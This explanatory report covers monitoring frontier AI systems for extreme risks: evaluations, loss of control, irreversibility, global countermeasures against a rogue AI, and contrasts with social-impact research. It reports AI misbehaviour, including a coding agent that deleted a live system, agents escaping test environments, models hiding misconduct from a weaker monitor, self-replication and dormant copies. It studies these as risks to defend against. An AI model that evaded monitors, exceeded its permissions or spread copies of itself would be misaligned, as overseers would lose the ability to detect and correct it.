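# Monitoring frontier AI systems for extreme risks, and the institutions it requires

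## What is extreme-risk monitoring, and what does it watch for?

Extreme-risk monitoring means finding out, early enough to act, whether the most capable AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale or have begun to behave in ways that lead towards it. It combines tests before a system's release, observation while the system runs, and a way to get worrying findings to someone who can intervene. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two 2023 papers, one on regulation and one on testing.

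*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. It says "could" because many of the precautions it proposed have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. The term "frontier AI system" now refers to one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the tools and software it runs in, so the group changes as developers release new models.

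Many of these systems now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight. This changes what a monitor has to look at, because a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete a file or start a program itself.

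*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines extreme harm roughly as tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. The harm must also be large relative to how widely people use the system. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinion, so it shows that the worry was common among people who build the technology but gives little information about how such a catastrophe would happen.

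### Evaluation and live monitoring

An evaluation is a planned test, usually run before release. A researcher chooses a task and the conditions, gives the system the task and scores what it does. Live monitoring is ongoing observation of a system during training, internal use or public use. The observer doesn't control most of the conditions and has to interpret whatever happens.

Evaluations alone miss a good deal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input at different times. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety,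 locates the main gap in the ordinary workplace, where an agent runs alongside old software that nobody tested it with, and the staff overseeing the agent do not fully understand it. In its example from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had a routine bug to fix but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

Rao and colleagues cover only the period after a system has gone into at least partial operation. That is too late to start monitoring for extreme risks. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers first use their most capable models inside the company, without external oversight, so monitoring that began at public release would miss the first weeks or months of a model's use.

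Testing and live monitoring also support each other. Tests can provoke, under safe conditions, behaviour that would be too dangerous to wait for in real use. Live monitoring can catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers turn such observations into new evaluations.

### Three sources of extreme harm

People may misuse a system. A criminal group or a hostile state may use it to attack computer networks or work on a biological weapon. In such cases, the system does roughly what its user wants.

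A system may also act on its own against its operators' wishes. The most serious form of this is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Loss of control comes in degrees, which the next section covers. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which a system undermines it. Bollinger and colleagues describe how operators who find an agent useful might check its work less critically, until they have handed over decisions they never meant to give away.

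The remaining source of extreme risk is AI development that moves faster than oversight. Developers use AI systems to build new models and, increasingly, to check whether those models are safe. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Casper and Mindermann warn that internal use of AI might speed up progress beyond what society can manage, and that it already makes it harder for companies to understand whether their own safety oversight works. This risk can arise without a malicious user or a disobedient system, so monitors have to track the pace of work inside a company. Even the basic measures for this are still immature, such as how research effort divides between people and AI, or whether automated safety work keeps up with automated work on capabilities.

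Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify the risks differently. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions and give runaway development no heading of its own among the risks. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field. Casper and Mindermann repeated the judgement in July 2026 while reporting growing evidence for each of those abilities.

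The rest of this report focuses on AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and on AI development that outpaces oversight. Both problems can start inside the company developing the AI, with no outside wrongdoer to notice. Misuse is still relevant at many points, because the hacking skills that would help a criminal would also help an AI agent that nobody controlled.

### The argument of 2023

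Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing AI models for extreme risks. At the time, developers already tested models for bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the copying of protected text, but few tests addressed harm on an extreme scale. The argument for adding such tests is that training gives models abilities that their developers neither sought nor foresaw. If nobody can infer those abilities from a model's design, someone has to test for them.

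"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including attacking computer systems, deceiving and persuading people, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, building other AI systems, recognising when a test is under way, and spreading copies of itself. A tendency evaluation (the paper's term is "alignment evaluation", and many researchers now say "propensity evaluation") tests what a model is inclined to do, including whether it pursues goals that differ from those its developer or user set, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against human interests.

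The two answers combine into a simple rule. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it turns against its operators. A model too weak to do great damage passes, whatever its inclinations. The release of a stronger model depends on firm controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its tendencies, and the assurance is harder to get. As Shevlane and colleagues observed, a model may say that it does not object to being shut down, but this tells a researcher little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

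Both answers then feed into decisions:

- On training, developers would test smaller models before a large training run, and test again at intervals during it. A bad result could lead them to delay or pause the run, study the cause, change the method, or settle for a weaker model.
- On release, they would start small and widen access as evidence of safety built up, and keep the option of withdrawing the model afterwards. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model within its own offices, might need testing first as well.
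- On security, they would count the model itself among the possible threats, next to dishonest staff and outside attackers. They would isolate it, control its network access and prepare ways to disable it quickly.

Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to report results to outsiders, so that other companies and regulators could learn from them. They said developers should avoid promising customers and investors firm release dates, because such a promise gives a company a reason to disregard its own tests.

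Researchers still distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring, and reports that capability alone does not explain the differences among 13 frontier models. This result is suggestive at most, because it depends on the framework's own 13 measures, but it counts against testing only what models can do. The 2023 scheme is less suited to runaway development. It lists the ability to build AI systems as a capability, but a test of one model cannot show how fast a company is handing its research over to that model. Shevlane and colleagues themselves called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

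### From a sign to an action that works

A test result or log entry has no effect until someone acts on it. In a hypothetical case, a developer has an agent maintain some of the company's software overnight, a job that needs one server. At two in the morning, the agent begins to use a second server that nobody assigned to it. A logging program records this warning sign, and at eight an analyst reads the entry and concludes that a faulty instruction does not explain it. She checks it against the company's rule that any unauthorised use of computing resources is a reason to suspend an agent. The manager on duty, who has the authority to suspend the agent, does so. The agent stops, and a search confirms that nothing it started is still running.

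Any of these steps could have failed. The logs might not have covered the second server, or might have been so long that nobody read them that day. The analyst might have mistaken the event for a bug. Casper and Mindermann argue that, in general, the risk from a worrying discovery depends largely on what the company does next, since it may escalate the discovery quickly or play it down in favour of other priorities.

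A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that calls for a stated safeguard or a halt. Some thresholds serve as early warnings and others as red lines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that signals when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. A threshold holds only if the company is willing to keep it, and Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after models crossed earlier thresholds.

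Authority can also be missing. The same 2025 assessment gave that developer half marks for its risk-tracking system and zero for designating people who can challenge management on risky decisions, because its framework mentioned none. The company may still have such people, but if nobody is named to press an unwelcome warning, the warning system is weak where commercial pressure is strongest. Finally, the action can fail even when everyone does their job. The manager might suspend the agent after it has already started another program elsewhere.

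Suppose that each of the six steps (sign, record, interpretation, comparison, decision, effective action) succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole sequence then succeeds only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 99% per step, it succeeds 94% of the time. In practice, the steps are not independent. An approaching launch can influence both the analyst's interpretation and the manager's decision, so failures would tend to be more common when stopping costs the company most.

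Conventional risk management has a similar sequence of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation (judging a risk against set criteria) and mitigation. Planning comes first because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the evidence arrives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows these stages and finds that emerging safety practice for frontier AI often fits the established frameworks poorly.

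One remedy for a fragile sequence is to add a second, run by people with different information and incentives. Several kinds of organisation could take part. Developers hold the fullest records and can stop a system directly. Government institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), study or test frontier models, though AISI is a research body and not a regulator. Independent assessors, such as the US nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), examine systems and developers' claims about them. Regulators can set standards, demand reports and punish breaches where the law lets them, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many agents run and can see traces of unusual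 activity, but according to Bollinger and colleagues, they do not currently watch for safety risks.

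## Why might a failure not be recoverable?

Most technologies become safe partly through accidents. A bridge collapses or an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and engineers and lawmakers change how the next one is built. The accidents do serious harm, but learning from them means that nobody has to foresee every fault. The case for monitoring frontier AI systems so early depends on the claim that this way of learning could fail.

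People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still correct what went wrong by switching the machine off, repairing the damage and changing the design. Some AI failures could make this impossible, either by killing people on a vast scale or by leaving things people need under the control of a system that nobody can stop. Protection against such failures has to be in place before the first one happens, so it has to be based on tests, experience with weaker systems and early signs of trouble.

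The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. On this definition, people can survive an existential disaster and still never recover from it. Bostrom argued that humanity learned to deal with danger from hazards that struck many times and left most people alive, such as wild animals, car accidents, epidemics, the world wars and the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. People waited to see what happened, contained the damage and did better next time. That approach doesn't work for existential risks, because a single disaster would leave no chance to recover and try again.

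His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but those working at the time had to settle the question by calculation, because nobody would have survived a test that ignited the atmosphere.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that developers must get AI far more capable than people right on the "first critical try". He thinks they can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose mistakes are survivable, but once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to learn from it.

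The usual way of training models makes an unrecoverable failure harder to prevent. Developers let a model act, mark the bad results and adjust the model. They can't do that with actions that would kill them, so they have to train the model in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, where it has very different options. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve this problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries to find out which ideas work. He also thinks failure is close to certain on the present course, but that is a much stronger claim and needs separate support. Someone who puts the chance of an unrecoverable failure at 1% can accept the argument from irreversibility and reject his forecast.

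### How people could lose the power to correct

The simplest reason a failure might not be recoverable is that a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can be copied. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, an option that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and nobody can make every holder delete it.

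Bostrom saw the same problem in biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the infected mice, and soon published the work. He found it hard to see how open research programmes could keep such information from spreading, however dangerous.

A developer that publishes a model can't repair or withdraw other people's copies when a fault comes to light. Publication alone doesn't amount to loss of control, though, because a published model does nothing until someone runs it, and the most capable ones need a lot of computing power.

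An agent might also spread copies of itself. Suppose the number of copies doubles every two days, a rate invented for illustration. Starting from one copy, there would be 2^(*t*/2) copies after *t* days, or about 6 after 5 days and about 33,000 after 30. On day 5, a few engineers could find and stop each copy. By day 30, the copies might be on machines belonging to thousands of owners in dozens of countries. Detection lag is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond. Each extra day of lag adds about 41% to the number of copies.

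Scarce computing power would limit real growth. If the system could reach only 1,000 suitable machines, the doubling would stop at about day 20. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a system at global scale would also need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People still maintain nearly all of these. The evidence for runaway copying is also thin. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, assumes a system that has spread around the world or is about to, and does not try to show how it would get there.

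Even if a failure doesn't spread, it could happen too fast for people to respond. Gruetzemacher warns of such losses of control, and in one of his scenarios many AI systems automatically compete for energy or money and exhaust the supply before anyone steps in. Stock exchanges and nuclear plants face a similar problem, so they have systems that automatically halt trading or shut down the reactor. These precedents are encouraging, but their designers knew which readings to watch, such as a falling price or a rising temperature. It is much less clear which reading should trigger a shutdown of a general-purpose agent.

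Yudkowsky's example of how quickly AI can overtake people is AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play huge numbers of games quickly. Most tasks offer neither advantage, so AlphaZero shows that machines can overtake people suddenly in some fields but is weak evidence of how fast they would do so in others.

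A system may also hide what it is doing, so that people lose time to act. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tested this in 400 simulated cases. The researchers placed models in closed environments, using scenarios that each included motive, capability and evasion, the three parts of the risk. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the objective and a second model, acting as a monitor, did not detect this from the finished record. Gemini 3 Pro had more failures than GPT-5.2, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well the two evaded the monitor.

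The researchers wrote the harmful motive into the scenarios and deliberately used an older model, GPT-4.1, as the monitor. Their results show that some models can hide misconduct from a weak monitor, but not how often models would do so in ordinary work.

A hostile system could keep hiding after it was discovered. Gruetzemacher points out that it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which could restart once people relaxed their emergency measures. Responders would therefore need to find every copy before restoring normal service, but they could not be certain they had found them all.

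The last mechanism is dependence, which can arise without a hostile system. Gruetzemacher describes people relying on AI for so long that they lose essential skills and control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Switching them off would still be possible, but it would stop services that nobody remembered how to run any other way. This is an extrapolation for AI, though the internet offers a partial precedent. Industrial control, finance, public safety and traffic management came to rely on it without anyone deciding that they all should at once.

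### What a late response would cost

Vermeer asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that threatened people and government on a catastrophic scale. He defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss of control. He examined three measures that could in principle reach the whole world.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

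The effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse on computers would be very uncertain. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer suspects that large computing centres, the most likely targets, would have good shielding. The pulse might instead badly damage electricity grids. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse would have to weaken the AI more than it weakened people's ability to keep fighting it, and a system with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people did.

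Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The internet's builders designed it to keep working when parts of it break, so it has few central points of failure. One approach would require control of most of the large companies that carry traffic between networks, many of them outside the United States. Another would disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three in allied countries. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need website names at all.

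Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. A successful shutdown would also cause serious economic and human harm. It would contain the AI without destroying it, and people would then have to organise the search for it without the internet.

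Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would take up the computing power it needs, and others would find and delete it. He thinks this is relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. A program searching for the rogue system might have whole data centres available, while the rogue system had to compete for each machine. But the controls that keep such a program obedient might also make it too weak to succeed, and without them it could become a second rogue system.

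Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention more important. But his study left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and plans that governments might have agreed beforehand. He expects more targeted measures to work better and cause less damage where people can identify the machines involved. How well a response works, and how much damage it does, therefore depend heavily on how far the system has spread before someone finds it.

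Responders also have to know what is causing the failure. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise, participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to attribute the attack correctly, because the international response depended on it.

### The value of waiting

When a step may be impossible to undo, delaying it has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this for the development of wild land. An owner who leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra value that a calculation ignoring future learning would miss. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it arises even for someone who cares only about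 the average outcome.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 200 if it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6. The developer could instead test the model for some months, which would reduce the gain from 10 to 7. If the tests always reveal the danger, the developer never releases a dangerous model, and waiting has an expected value of 0.96 × 7 = 6.72.

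| Situation | Release now | Wait and test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss of 200, tests find every dangerous model | 1.6 | 6.72 |
| Loss of 200, tests miss half the dangerous models | 1.6 | 2.72 |
| Loss of 200, tests find nothing and release follows | 1.6 | −1.28 |
| Repairable loss of 20, tests find every dangerous model | 8.8 | 6.72 |

Even imperfect tests can justify the delay. With these figures, waiting is better than releasing now if the tests catch more than 36% of dangerous models, but worse if the developer learns nothing from the delay. When the developer can repair the harm, so that the loss is only 20, releasing now is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 8.8, which is better than waiting even for perfect tests. A software company reasons in roughly this way when it ships a product early and fixes the faults as customers find them.

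The example assumes that no one else creates the danger while the developer waits. Yudkowsky doubts this. He guesses that five others will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, society suffers the loss anyway, and one developer's decision to wait has a value of −1.28 on the figures above. Waiting is then worthwhile only if others wait too, or if people use the time to build defences that work against everyone's models.

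Another weakness of the method is that nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The larger the loss, the more the answer depends on that probability. If the loss is 2,000, immediate release is a bad choice at any risk above about 0.5%, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 5% will disagree about the release even if they accept the same method.

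A developer can sometimes avoid the dilemma by letting customers use a model that runs on its own computers. The developer still gets much of the gain, learns from real use and can withdraw the model. This protects against faults that appear gradually, but much less against an agent that escapes during the trial.

### Smaller failures and the warnings they give

So far, the argument has treated failures as either recoverable or not. In practice, they come in degrees. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from an organisation that tests models for deception and hidden goals, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The result was three degrees of loss of control:

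- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the US government requires before it treats an event as a national one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A lasting loss of control that people survive fits poorly into this scheme. Gruetzemacher puts it among the cases where recovery is impossible, and notes that such cases could leave humanity permanently marginalised without killing everyone. The argument from irreversibility applies to this outcome as much as to extinction, because the survivors would no longer be able to correct what happened.

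Known incidents fall well short of an unrecoverable failure. Even the breakouts of 2026, in which agents escaped the limits of their test environments, ended with people back in control. If failures get worse in stages, developers may learn what they need to know from the early ones before a fatal one is possible.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of shifting from this claim to a different one, that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects the second claim and thinks that experiments and trial and error with earlier systems will teach researchers a lot.

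Yudkowsky also says that weaker systems provide plenty of information, but the two men differ over how much of it will still apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to stay hidden until a system is dangerous, and others to return after an early fix. Researchers could try to provoke these problems in advance, but he says that to succeed they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in a laboratory, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

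Deception partly tests the disagreement. Yudkowsky used it as an example of a problem that would appear at the superintelligent level, and guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after deception did. Researchers have already seen early forms of deception in far weaker models, including in the contained simulations described above. This favours Christiano, because researchers can study the problem while mistakes are still survivable. But if Yudkowsky's guess about the order is right, many problems will arrive later, when good behaviour under observation has become weaker evidence of safety.

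Warnings also help only if someone notices them and acts. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it happened anyway. The warnings did not remove each side's reasons to continue. Commercial pressure can likewise lead an AI company to continue despite warnings. A run of contained incidents may even make matters worse if managers take containment as proof that their safeguards are adequate.

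Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. People might create this state by giving capable systems more access to important services, or a system might widen its own access. Either way, years could pass without an incident. That could be because the safeguards work or because the triggering malfunction hasn't happened yet, and no one could tell which from the record alone.

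Containing a weaker system also does not guarantee success with a stronger one. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which stop once someone breaks the connection driving them, from hostile systems, which adapt to the response. Lessons from one accident usually apply to the next of the same kind, but a hostile system that is better at hiding, copying itself or finding other routes may defeat a method that stopped its predecessor.

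A more sweeping objection is that humanity could never lose the ability to recover. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies claims that people aren't powerful enough to build something that could annihilate everyone, and are capable enough to recover from their own design errors. Humanity's record of recovering from disasters fits this claim but is weak evidence for it, because nobody could have recorded a disaster that left no survivors.

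Better defences could weaken the argument from irreversibility more than any reading of history could. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical US infrastructure, even against a future superintelligence. Gruetzemacher, building on related RAND work, wants engineers to rely on physical and mathematical limits that no system can overcome, however intelligent. For example, they could give people physical controls that quickly shut down energy infrastructure, or build autonomous machines whose hardware won't run without cryptographic authorisation. The aim is to make otherwise unrecoverable failures recoverable, though very expensive. Such barriers would also work against a rival's model or a stolen one, whereas a single developer's decision to wait would not. Engineers can test the individual barriers now,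 but not against a superintelligent attacker.

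## How does it differ from research on AI's social impact?

Social-impact research is the study of how AI affects people, work, institutions and culture as it spreads. Researchers might examine whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, or whether young programmers are finding fewer jobs. Extreme-risk monitoring covers many of the same models and companies, and sometimes uses the same records, but it differs in what there is to observe. Most social effects have already reached many people, and researchers can count them. No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so anyone monitoring for that has to reason from earlier signs.

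### How researchers study social impact

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, and concentrates on active, measurable harms. It covers only impacts that were already documented or that followed directly from current and emerging methods, so it leaves out much of what extreme-risk monitors worry about.

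Their framework came out of workshops with thirty experts and a year of literature reviews. Researchers can examine seven of its categories before anyone has chosen a use for the model: bias, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. Five more cover effects on society, such as inequality, the concentration of authority, and changes to work and creativity.

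A bias audit can examine the associations stored in a model's weights or its output on a task. For example, an auditor might have a model write job references for applicants who differ only in their first names, then compare the adjectives. Solaiman and colleagues warn that many bias tests compare only two groups, and that tests for stereotypes can flag a neutral fact, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. They think no fixed test can be enough, because the meaning of social categories changes between places and over time.

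A biased or false answer also does little harm if nobody relies on it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides evaluation into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, researchers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, using experiments or observation in a workplace such as a hospital. At the systemic impact layer, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the media.

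Weidinger and colleagues thought that AI developers were best placed to test capabilities, application makers to study users, and governments and other outside groups to study society. They collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested only capabilities. Social-impact researchers and extreme-risk monitors both find it much easier to test a model than to find out how it affects users and society.

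Surveys and usage data help fill that gap. For its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) samples conversations daily and uses software to classify what each one produced. It matches the tasks to occupations and compares them with US wage statistics. In April 2026 it also began surveying users about their work, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions.

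Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs, while the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own prospects. People who already like AI may delegate more to it, so delegating may not have caused the optimism.

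The respondents were also far from typical. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, and the analysis left out infrequent users. The survey therefore measures what active Claude users expect, and official labour statistics are a better guide to whether jobs are disappearing. Researchers can at least check those expectations against next year's statistics.

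### Common effects and rare failures

| | Social-impact research | Extreme-risk monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What people study | Effects on users, workers, institutions and culture | Dangerous abilities and tendencies of frontier AI systems, and the pace of development inside companies |
| How often the event occurs | Often every day, across many people | Rarely or never so far, though warning signs are more common |
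| Evidence | Surveys, labour statistics, field studies, bias audits, usage data | Tests, records of single runs, contained incidents, and reasoning about what could follow |
| Time available | Usually months or years | Perhaps only hours once an agent escapes, but longer if a test gives the warning |
| Who can see the evidence | Many outsiders, though companies hold the usage data | Mainly the developer and anyone it lets in |
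| Possible response | Change the product, compensate people, retrain workers, pass a law | Stop the run, withhold the model, strengthen safeguards; perhaps nothing effective after a wide spread |

The most important difference in the table is how often the event occurs, because frequent events let researchers correct their mistakes. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of energy use. A developer can measure how much electricity a model consumes and treat the figure as an early indicator of environmental damage. Other researchers can later study the actual damage around data centres and adjust the indicator if it was misleading.

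Nobody can check an early indicator of human extinction in this way. If a model hides misconduct or breaks out of a test environment, any estimate of how much that raises the chance of a catastrophe depends on an argument about what future systems would do. Competent people can therefore disagree about the danger even when they agree on every observation.

Weidinger and colleagues discuss Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easier to change when it is evaluated early, but better understood when it is evaluated later. They think software eases the dilemma somewhat, because developers can update a product after release, and they recommend evaluating it repeatedly throughout its life. This suits problems that developers can correct, such as a chatbot performing badly in some languages, but it may not be enough for extreme risks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety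 Policies*, argues that institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics learned to coordinate largely by experience, and that this may be unacceptable or impossible for advanced AI because failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. If a failure is also irreversible, evaluating the system afterwards comes too late to correct it.

The contrast also has limits on the social side, because some social harms take a long time to confirm. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected for years before there was evidence. Such harms can be small for each user but serious in total, and they can be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Correcting the product later doesn't undo the harm already done.

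### One set of logs, read in two ways

Anthropic has used the same kind of records for both monitoring and research on social impact. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses AI models to summarise conversations and group them, so that staff can see broad patterns without reading what users wrote.

Clio studies ordinary use by summarising each conversation without private details, then grouping similar summaries. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then titles and describes each remaining group, and a further check removes groups that still contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it recovered the correct categories 94% of the time.

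Anthropic's Clio tool analyzed a million real conversations and found that web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of use. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. A single conversation hardly matters to findings like these, so discarding the unusual ones protects people's privacy with little effect on the results.

For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues loosened their privacy rules. They kept small groups of conversations, skipped the final privacy check and allowed a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but by looking at them as a group, the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam and banned them.

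Even this search depended on behaviour being repeated. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. An agent that turned against its operators only once would be just as hard to find.

Suppose a company has records of a million agent sessions, and in one of them an agent copies confidential files to an outside computer. If a task makes up 10% of use, a researcher can estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points from a random sample of 10,000 sessions. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the sample has only a 1% chance of including the dangerous session.

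A monitor would have to search all million sessions. If an automatic detector wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and, at best, one true one. To tell them apart quickly, the monitor needs the exact commands, the times, the permissions the agent had and the account that started it, not just a summary such as "file management". A social-impact researcher would rightly remove much of this detail, so keeping one set of logs for both uses requires separate rules on who may see what.

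Monitoring and social impact research can still inform each other. In October 2024, Anthropic gave a model the ability to operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of sessions in which the model did so, to look for risks its testers hadn't foreseen. A broad survey like this can show which new uses deserve closer monitoring, even if it misses the single worst session.

### Harms that build up without a sudden event

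Some catastrophes could happen without any single run of an AI system looking dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to replace human work with AI. No system would need to seize power, and the models might do exactly what their users asked.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it relied instead on taxing AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken. People could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the work.

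Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions, because a company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Changes in one area would also affect others, because companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and then grow richer under friendlier laws. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

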